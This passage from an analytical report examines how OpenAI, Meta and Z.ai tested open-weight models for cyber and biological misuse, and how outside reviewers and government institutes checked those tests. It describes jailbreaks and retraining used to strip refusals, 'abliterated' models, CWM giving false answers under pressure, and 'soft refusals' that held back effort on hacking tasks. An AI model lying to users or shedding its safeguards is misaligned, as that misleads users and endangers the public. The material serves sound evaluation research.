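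The second claim raises the problem of unequal elicitation, because OpenAI tried hard to draw out the full ability of gpt-oss but did much less for the rival models.

| Model in OpenAI's biology tests | How OpenAI dealt with refusals | Further training for biology |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, worst-case version | Retrained the model to comply | Yes |
| o3 | Used an internal version that does not refuse | No |
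| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Used jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) | No |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they didn't have the capacity to retrain every rival. They argue that the difference makes their conclusion safer, because most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still did better really was more capable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the retrained gpt-oss scores 45% on some test and a rival model scores 40% as published. Training the rival might raise its score to 45%, in which case gpt-oss would add nothing, or the training might not help at all. Either way, an attacker can get at least 40% without gpt-oss, so the release adds at most five points.

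But this limit holds only if 45% is the most anyone could get out of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that. Their training data were small and incomplete. Their scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, were simple. Other researchers had improved results by having one model delegate parts of a task to others. An attacker might also restore some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. If better methods could raise gpt-oss to 55% and helped the rival less, the release would add more than the test suggested.

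The same problem affects the comparison with o3, but there the unequal treatment doesn't help. If simple scaffolds lowered both models' scores, both models were closer to High than those scores implied. Comparing two underestimates can show which model is better, but it can't show that either is below a fixed threshold.

OpenAI's claim that similar models already existed also relies on a comparison other than the worst-case one. To make the conditions more equal, Wallace and colleagues compared the rivals with the original gpt-oss, before malicious fine-tuning and without a web browser. On most tests, they found another open-weight model at or near its level. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the retraining that the study was meant to take into account, and two models that score the same when released can respond quite differently to training.

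The researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that appeared to be built on DeepSeek R1 with web access, to get some idea of what a rival could do with better tools. This was a sensible substitute, but it couldn't measure the effect of deliberate training in biology.

Some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, particularly in the cyber tests, so a three-point gap between two models may be noise. Test scores also leave out other reasons an attacker might prefer one model, such as how easy it is to run or retrain and how often it hallucinates.

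The baseline also changed during the assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained model was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found in its own tests that they performed at a similar level to gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished its assessment a few weeks earlier, its claim about marginal risk would have been noticeably weaker for the same model. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small advances can add up to a dangerous one.

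On the whole, the study suggests that in August 2025 gpt-oss was probably not capable enough to automate serious cyberattacks, and that it probably added only a little to the biological help already available from open-weight models. The abstract of the version that Wallace and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, similarly describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

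### What the outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied hacking by AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*.

METR published its own account of the review in October 2025. OpenAI had shown METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. METR and the other reviewers could also question the researchers in a meeting. But the preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model on which the company had already tried malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers were therefore advising on how to do the gpt-oss experiment, which OpenAI carried out afterwards.

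OpenAI also restricted what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, since it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that passed it might well have had to be rated High. The review led to some real changes:

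- OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, corrected it and tested all the models again.
- It added training data in which the model had to find errors in biological protocols, so that the worst-case version would be better prepared for this kind of test.
- It described the assumed attacker more clearly and reported how the model did with only its refusals removed, which helps readers separate unwillingness from inability.
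- It showed how scores changed when the model had more attempts or more computing time.

METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, and the figures in METR's table add up to eight, so the two largely agree about what happened.

OpenAI explained in the model card why it had rejected the three remaining urgent recommendations from the whole group of reviewers. One was to use a stronger scaffold in every test, letting the model make several attempts and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little improvement from using it in the others. Another was to leave ProtocolQA out of the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

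The reviewers' third recommendation was that OpenAI estimate how well an attacker could do by using a stronger closed model for most of the work and turning to the open-weight model only when the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless proxy tasks, so the calculation would show little. That is a reasonable objection to the calculation, but it also means the tests can't show how useful gpt-oss would be when a closed model refuses.

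METR's main remaining doubt was about the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, including which expert baselines the model would have to beat, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. It didn't share them, explain the reasoning behind them or describe how it had registered them. This is a serious gap, because the assessment's central claim is that gpt-oss did not reach High. Outsiders can compare most of the scores with those of human experts and other models, but not with the standard OpenAI applied.

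METR also noted that it had not been asked about actors with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker. For example, a biotechnology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Someone with far less money and skill could download the result. The assumed budget of several million dollars would not limit that person, since the start-up would have paid for the training.

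METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published study from the passage about the criteria for High, on the grounds that drafts are confidential.

### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI has released smaller or more specialised open-weight models since gpt-oss, but apparently no new general-purpose one. In October 2025 it published two versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to classify content according to a written policy, such as a website's rules for posts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, in case people used the models as chatbots. OpenAI didn't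 repeat the malicious fine-tuning because it reasoned that the earlier results still applied, as it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training the new versions.

This seems reasonable for a content classifier but would be a poor general rule. Wallace and colleagues found that general weaknesses, such as bad time management, were the main limit on gpt-oss's hacking ability. A new version with better general skills could therefore be more dangerous even if its developer added no security data.

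These tests were less relevant to the next release, Privacy Filter, which Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) dates to 22 April 2026. The model finds names, account numbers and other personal details in a text so that users can remove them. It has 1.5 billion parameters and labels text instead of generating it, so it can't write code or explain a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's announcement included figures for how accurately the model finds personal data but did not mention any tests for cyber or biological misuse.

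OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 contains no open-weight models, so gpt-oss-120b still seems to be its most capable open-weight model. OpenAI has therefore not had to apply malicious fine-tuning to a stronger one. Wallace and colleagues expected that this test could become harder to pass. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

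## Code World Model: comparing a coding model with models already public

In September 2025 Meta published Code World Model (CWM), a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Coding models learn mainly from the text of programs, but Meta also trained CWM on what happens when programs run, so that it would learn to predict the effect of a line of code or a command. According to Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)*, the page that accompanies the weights, this training data included over 200 million records of what was in memory as Python programs ran and three million records of a model working in a computing environment.

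CWM fixed 53.9% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, or 65.8% with extra computing time. gpt-oss-120b, which has almost four times as many parameters, fixed 62%. CWM can run on a single 80 GB GPU when its weights are compressed. The licence allows only non-commercial research, and downloaders must share their contact details, but neither condition is likely to deter a criminal.

Meta dates its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* to 24 September 2025. A copy on the preprint server arXiv is dated 11 May 2026, but its bibliography lists the other models' documentation as accessed on 18 September 2025. The tests therefore describe the models of 2025, which is also why the arXiv copy uses the wording of a framework that Meta had replaced in April 2026.

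### Deciding by comparison

Meta tested Llama 3.1 405B with volunteers, and OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to test how it could be misused. Meta's assessment of CWM took less work. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes automated tests of CWM and three open-weight models that were already public: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta argued that if CWM was no more capable than these models, releasing it would add little risk, because an attacker would gain little from having it as well.

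The argument fits Meta's 2025 framework, which counted existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has. A model no better than those can hardly give an attacker the significant uplift needed for a high-risk rating, so Meta would rate it moderate. Exame's *Meta quer evitar desenvolver IA de alto risco, aponta relatório interno* explains that Meta could release a moderate-risk model with security measures suited to the form of release.

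One good baseline would be enough for this argument, because an attacker needs only one good model. More baselines can only make the rule easier to pass.

Meta repeatedly describes CWM's results as "at or below" those of its peers, meaning that CWM did not beat the best of the three on a given test. CWM still did better than gpt-oss-120b on one cyber test, Llama 4 Maverick on another, and both Llama and Qwen3-Coder on a biology test. Comparing CWM with the best baseline is reasonable, since an attacker can choose a different model for each job. But Meta didn't specify how large a lead would have made it withhold CWM, or what it would have done if CWM had led on one test and trailed on the others.

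Meta took some care to avoid underestimating the baseline models. It used the settings their developers recommend, gave every model the same high limit on answer length, and ran common benchmarks to check that none of the three was performing unusually badly on Meta's systems.

### The hacking tests

One of the four cyber tests, WMDP-Cyber, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could be useful in an attack. In the other three, the model worked as an agent, writing commands for a program to run and using the results to decide what to do next. Its two tools were a Bash shell for giving commands to the operating system and a Python shell for running code.

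Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt, and Meta reported pass@10. Meta chose the time limit after observing that successful attempts usually finished well within it and that more time added very little.

| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber, correct answers | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Cybench, challenges solved (of 40) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
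| Hack The Box, machines compromised (of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% |
| Native code exploitation, challenges solved (of 12) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Cybench is a public set of professional-level CTFs from past competitions, covering areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. The models got no hints. Meta's percentages work out to seven of the 14 easy challenges for CWM, two of the 18 medium ones and one of the eight hard ones. (The difficulty ratings reflect how quickly people solved the challenges in competition, which is not always what makes them hard for a model.)

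For the Hack The Box test, Meta used ten simulated machines from the service that also hosted its Llama 3.1 hacking study. This time Meta told the models about the target, the types of flaw it contained and the steps to take. If a model failed at a step, Meta gave it the result and let it try the next one. For example, if a model couldn't find the vulnerable function in a web service, Meta would name the function and let the model try to write the exploit. Even with this help, no model fully compromised a machine.

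Meta wrote the native code challenges and kept them private, so the models are unlikely to have seen solutions in training. The models had to exploit a flaw in a compiled program, usually to run their own code on a remote system. Each model solved only one or two easy challenges. They lost track of long sequences of steps, guessed when they could have used a debugger, and could not invent techniques that weren't already widely documented. This last weakness is the most relevant to Meta's Cyber 2 scenario, in which a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-secured software.

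Meta acknowledges that the tests largely miss cloud systems and long, coordinated attacks. The tests are also an outdated guide to what open-weight models can do, because newer models of CWM's size are much better at programming.

### How much chance could explain

Meta published 95% confidence intervals for its question-and-answer tests but not for the three agentic cyber tests, which have far fewer items. Readers can estimate the missing intervals from the scores.

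Suppose the 40 Cybench challenges are independent samples from a much larger set of similar challenges. CWM solved a share p = 10/40 = 0.25 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, estimates the share it would solve of the larger set:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of challenges, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For CWM this gives

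(0.25 + 0.048 ± 0.143) / 1.096

or about 14% to 40%. The 11 challenges that gpt-oss-120b solved give an interval of about 16% to 43%. The two overlap almost completely, so Cybench can't show which model is better.

Meta's rule depends on the difference between the models. Newcombe's method, a related method for two separate samples, gives a range for that difference from 21 percentage points in favour of gpt-oss-120b to 16 points in favour of CWM. A 16-point lead for CWM would matter a great deal when the best public model solves 27.5%.

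The smaller tests are even less precise. Solving one of 12 native code challenges is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 35%, and compromising none of ten machines is compatible with a rate of up to about 28%.

These intervals are rough. Meta didn't draw the challenges at random, and a model that fails at one cryptography puzzle may fail at similar ones for the same reason. If so, the real uncertainty is greater than calculated. The scores also depend on luck within the ten attempts. A challenge that a model solves in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of counting as solved, so a second run of the whole test might well have given CWM a score of nine or twelve.

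On the other hand, all four models attempted the same challenges, which should make a comparison more precise than one between separate samples. Meta could have counted the challenges that CWM solved and gpt-oss-120b did not, which matters more for marginal risk than the totals do. CWM solved ten challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. If CWM's ten were all among those 11, it offers an attacker almost nothing new on this test, but if they were ten different ones, it offers a lot. Meta gives only totals and a breakdown by difficulty. The breakdown shows that CWM solved at least one challenge that gpt-oss-120b did not, because CWM solved a hard one and gpt-oss-120b solved none. However, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick also solved one hard challenge each, possibly the same one that CWM solved.

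The cyber scores are therefore weak evidence that CWM was no better at hacking than the best public model, but better evidence that it was bad at hacking. A model that can't break into any of ten practice machines, even when someone supplies the result of every step it fails, is unlikely to break into a well-defended company on its own. Meta could have put more weight on this. But to argue from CWM's ability alone, Meta would have had to try harder to draw that ability out, by giving the model more than two tools and perhaps training it further.

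### Chemistry and biology

Meta has two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a model helps people with low or moderate skill make medium-impact weapons. In the other, it helps highly skilled people make high-impact biological weapons. Meta's tests for CWM included public question sets, private tests from SecureBio and its own proxy evaluations. For one proxy evaluation, outside experts chose 15 relatively harmless organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote protocols for obtaining and growing them. Meta then asked the models 400 questions about missing steps and errors in the protocols.

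CWM scored lowest of the four models on eight of the nine tests in the report's chemical and biological tables. The exception is BioLP-Bench, in which a model has to find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure. CWM scored 17.7%, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder but behind gpt-oss-120b at 25.0%.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, CWM scored 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. Here the intervals don't overlap. Meta calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and measures how much the average changes. Meta sampled both the questions and the repeated answers to each question, so the intervals account for the limited number of questions and the variation in each model's answers. The same method would have worked for the cyber challenges.

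The comparison with public models is much more convincing in biology than in cybersecurity, but the absolute scores are less reassuring. Human experts scored 22% on the virology test, slightly below CWM. On a molecular biology test, CWM scored 32.7% and the experts 33%. A coding model with no particular training in biology was about as good as the experts at these written questions. Meta's case for release therefore depends on gpt-oss-120b being already available and better, and the comparison can't show whether OpenAI was right to publish that model.

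Small changes in prompting made little difference. Meta tried six system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a question), including an elaborate one that told CWM to act as a panel of three experts. Using no system prompt worked about as well as any other option, so Meta reported those scores. Tools had a much larger effect. When the models could search a collection containing the relevant papers, their scores on a test of the scientific literature rose dramatically. Meta warns that good tools can hide differences between models, which is a problem for a decision based on those differences.

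### Honesty, and the results Meta withheld

Meta also tested CWM's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. The only propensity result it published comes from MASK, a set of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs, for instance by instructing it to make a false statement. The testers first establish what the model believes without the pressure, then check whether its answer under pressure contradicts that belief. Refusing or avoiding the question counts as honest.

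The normalised honesty score counts only cases in which the testers could establish what the model knows. CWM scored 44.8% when the judge saw only its final answer and 55.5% when the judge also saw its reasoning, because its reasoning often contained the truth even when its final answer was false. Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.8%, Qwen3-Coder 48.4% and gpt-oss-120b 87.3%.

CWM's final answers were far less honest than those of gpt-oss-120b. CWM also scored slightly below Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, though its confidence interval overlaps with theirs. The honesty results did not affect the release decision, since honesty was not one of the catastrophic risks in Meta's framework.

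Meta found that CWM usually lied when its reasoning didn't mention the conflict between the instructions and the facts. A system prompt telling the model to look for such conflicts and discuss them raised the score from 44.8% to about 57%. Meta didn't test whether this made the model worse at other tasks. The prompt also helps only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

Meta tested for power-seeking and for failures of corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but did not publish the results. It wrote that they revealed nothing concerning and that the research was still too immature for "meaningful interpretation". These statements are in some tension, because results that nobody can interpret offer little reassurance. Meta could have published the results and stated their limitations, as it did for its other tests.

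### The assumption about the attacker

The most serious gap in the assessment is that Meta did no malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". Meta said it planned to try the method in later assessments.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety evaluations, considered the assumption completely wrong for an open-weight model. A single expert can remove a model's safety training, or train it for something dangerous, and publish the new weights for everyone else to download. METR made a similar point about gpt-oss, and the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show that people do share modified versions. Meta must have known this could happen, because it cites OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing Llama 3's safety training in minutes.

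With CWM, an attacker might not need to remove anything. Besides the finished model, Meta published the weights from after pre-training and after an intermediate stage of fine-tuning. Someone who wants to train CWM for a different purpose can start from either.

How much the omission matters depends on the kind of retraining. Removing refusals would hardly have changed the scores on the question-and-answer tests, because CWM refused 0.12% of the WMDP-Cyber questions and none in the other 12 tests for which Meta gives a rate. Stein-Perlman also thought that refusals might not have invalidated the results, since models generally answer harmless proxy questions.

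The published scores can't, however, show how much CWM would have improved if it had been trained to be better at hacking or biology. The best reply to the criticism is that Meta was making a relative claim, which needs less exact tests than an absolute one. Stein-Perlman suggested this himself, although he thought the tests were mediocre. He recalled that other researchers had raised a score on an older Meta security benchmark from 5% to 100% by letting the model reason step by step and use tools. Underestimating a model this badly invalidates an argument that it is incapable, but matters less in a comparison if the same flaw lowers all the scores by a similar amount.

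The reply extends to retraining, because an attacker who can retrain CWM can also retrain Qwen3-Coder or gpt-oss-120b. If a baseline is ahead before retraining, CWM overtakes it only if

gain for CWM > gain for the baseline + the baseline's lead

In virology, gpt-oss-120b led CWM by about 17 percentage points, so CWM would have to benefit far more from retraining to overtake it, which is possible but not very likely. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b led by only one challenge. OpenAI had found that retraining barely improved gpt-oss-120b's hacking, so its gain on Cybench was probably close to zero. If the same training had helped CWM solve even two more challenges, CWM would have come out ahead.

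CWM probably would not have overtaken every public model, but Meta's tests don't establish this. Qwen3-Coder matched it on Cybench and has 15 times as many parameters. A larger model will often gain at least as much from the same training, although retraining it takes much more hardware. OpenAI had outlined malicious fine-tuning seven weeks earlier, so Meta could at least have tried a small version of the experiment.

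### When a baseline holds back

A comparison of abilities also goes wrong if one of the models isn't trying. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy for solving a challenge and didn't carry it out. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* calls these answers possible "soft refusals" and suggests that they may partly explain why gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard challenges. (Wallace and colleagues reported that the original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so Meta's prompts or its definition of a refusal may have been different.)

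Soft refusals lower a baseline's score, which makes Meta's rule stricter. If gpt-oss-120b could solve 13 challenges without its refusals, an attacker who removes them already has a model that capable, and CWM, which solved ten, is further behind than the measured scores show. Correcting for the refusals would strengthen the case for release.

But Meta also notes, without limiting this to gpt-oss-120b, that a model under test sometimes described the steps without taking them, possibly because of its safety training. If CWM did this too, its own score is too low, and correcting it could put CWM ahead. Meta counted outright refusals on the question-and-answer tests but gives no count of soft refusals on the hacking tests. Counting them would be difficult, since a model that doesn't know what to do next may also give a vague answer. Training every model to comply before testing would have largely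 removed this ambiguity.

The instructions for using tools may have caused a similar problem. Meta told every model to write its commands as code blocks in ordinary messages and never to use its built-in method of calling tools. A model trained on a different format may do worse under these instructions, which could have lowered the baselines' scores, CWM's or both.

### Meta's open models since CWM

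Meta's April 2026 framework requires extra training in the dangerous domain before an open release, a step missing from CWM's assessment. It also adds loss of control to the risks Meta assesses, so it now formally covers questions like those behind the withheld results. Meta promised to publish Safety and Preparedness Reports covering its tests, its reasons for deployment and the limitations it is still working on. The framework applies to frontier models whether or not Meta publishes their weights, and Meta intends to review it at least once a year.

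Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the first model from a training system that Meta had rebuilt over nine months, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that in August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

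Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than CWM. Meta trained it largely to imitate Muse Spark, a process called distillation. Muse Glimmer fixed 76.0% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with CWM's 53.9% eleven months earlier, so it is clearly better at programming.

Yet Meta published less about Glimmer's ability to hack. According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed it as a precaution and rated its risk moderate or lower in all three areas. But Meta inferred the cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from the same ratings for Muse Spark 1.0, which is broadly more capable. The card gives no cyber scores and mentions no malicious fine-tuning.

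The inference is plausible, since a small model trained to imitate a larger one will usually be weaker. But whether it holds depends on what the rating for Muse Spark covered. If that rating relied partly on the protections around a hosted service, it doesn't apply to weights that anyone can retrain. A "broadly weaker" model could also be just as good as the larger one at a particular skill.

Meta did publish biology scores for Glimmer. They show how much the standard of comparison had risen since CWM.

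| Test | CWM (2025) | Best baseline for CWM | Muse Glimmer (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 48.1% | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 47.4% | 41.5% | 58.9% |

The set-ups may have differed between the two years, so small differences in score mean little. Still, Glimmer scored higher on the human pathogen test than any of the models Meta had used to judge CWM. Meta compared Glimmer with two newer models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, and with Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It concluded that Glimmer was roughly in line with the models of its size and below the larger ones, and therefore unlikely to enable new threats. On ProtocolQA, Glimmer beat both models of its size and came within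 two points of Kimi K3.

Meta also tested Glimmer on the particular obstacles that would stop a real attacker, and again rated it moderate or lower. The main text of the Muse Glimmer team's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), mentions chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control assessments but gives no scores for them.

Meta released the promised weights of Muse Spark on 15 October 2026, about nine weeks after the announcement, under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that it is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with additional safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Meta's strongest models remain available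 only through its services.

Meta says that Muse Spark Open passed release criteria derived from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's framework was called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April, so Meta has apparently renamed it or written another. Mint gives neither the criteria nor the scores. A comparison like the one for CWM might have favoured release, since Kimi K3 outscored Muse Spark Open on a coding test, 85 to 76.4, according to figures that Arab48 traces to Meta. But Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools, and neither test measures how well it can attack a network.

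## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: outside tests after the weights were public

Meta and OpenAI published their own arguments for releasing Code World Model and gpt-oss. Much of the public evidence about misuse of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in the summer of 2026, comes from outsiders who tested the models once anyone could download them.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at first only through its own services. Both are general-purpose models particularly good at coding. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 comes from post-training, the later stage that trains a model to carry out tasks.

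### What Z.ai published about its models

The best account of Z.ai's own testing of GLM-5.2 is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. The report lists Z.ai's published results alongside CAISI's own. Z.ai had published coding scores, but CAISI found no self-reported results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attacks that hijack the model.

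Z.ai was more open about GLM-5.3's abilities. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company gives scores on three hacking benchmarks and acknowledges that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. The figures for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, are those Z.ai reported at the launch, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

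| Z.ai's reported results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in code and confirming them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

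GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws on CyberGym but completed only about half as many exploitation tasks on ExploitGym. Its advantage over GLM-5.2 is also much larger in exploitation than in finding flaws.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The card nevertheless calls the new ability "emergent", which makes it sound like a by-product of better coding. Z.ai may have been surprised by how much the model improved, but it would have expected some improvement from this training.

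This improvement also shows that tests of GLM-5.2 couldn't establish how capable someone with enough resources could make it. Anyone who downloaded the model in June had the same base model that Z.ai turned into GLM-5.3 by August. OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Z.ai's extra training more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score. Few attackers could afford post-training on that scale.

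The card gives no results for refusals or for chemical and biological misuse, and it sets no risk threshold that would have stopped the release. At the launch, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. The safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It evidently did some safety work, but readers can't tell from the card what the assessments found.

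### How far GLM-5.2 was behind closed models

Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two software companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that the model matched leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a broader set of tasks and found a clearer gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran in July. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a web service. AISI graded these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen required only a technical background, and eight would typically require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts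 at each task.

At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The other kind of test used cyber ranges. The one AISI describes in detail involves a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty sticking to a long plan.

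AISI's headline figure, that open models trail closed ones by "4 to 7 months", therefore combines results from two different tests rather than giving a margin of error around one estimate. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The headline figure also understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, which was more than seven months. V4-Pro got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

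AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. But a lag in months depends partly on when companies release models. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump it had seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

CAISI reached much the same estimate using a different method. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up was working. Its main hacking test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model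 reaches, from reproducing a crash to running its own code.

| CAISI's results | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

To combine such results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is

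p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

This lets testers compare models that haven't all attempted the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points ahead would have odds of 10 to 4, or a success rate of about 71%.

By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again means a lag of four months. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. But the method reduces hacking ability to a single number, so it can't show whether a model is unusually good at one kind of attack.

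Both institutes probably underestimated what an attacker could do with GLM-5.2, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the model's full capabilities and CAISI did not test a version with its refusals removed. But AISI's ranges had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that gets halfway through one of them might not get nearly as far in a real network.

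### What GLM-5.2 refused

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, published a harsher assessment of GLM-5.2 in August. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

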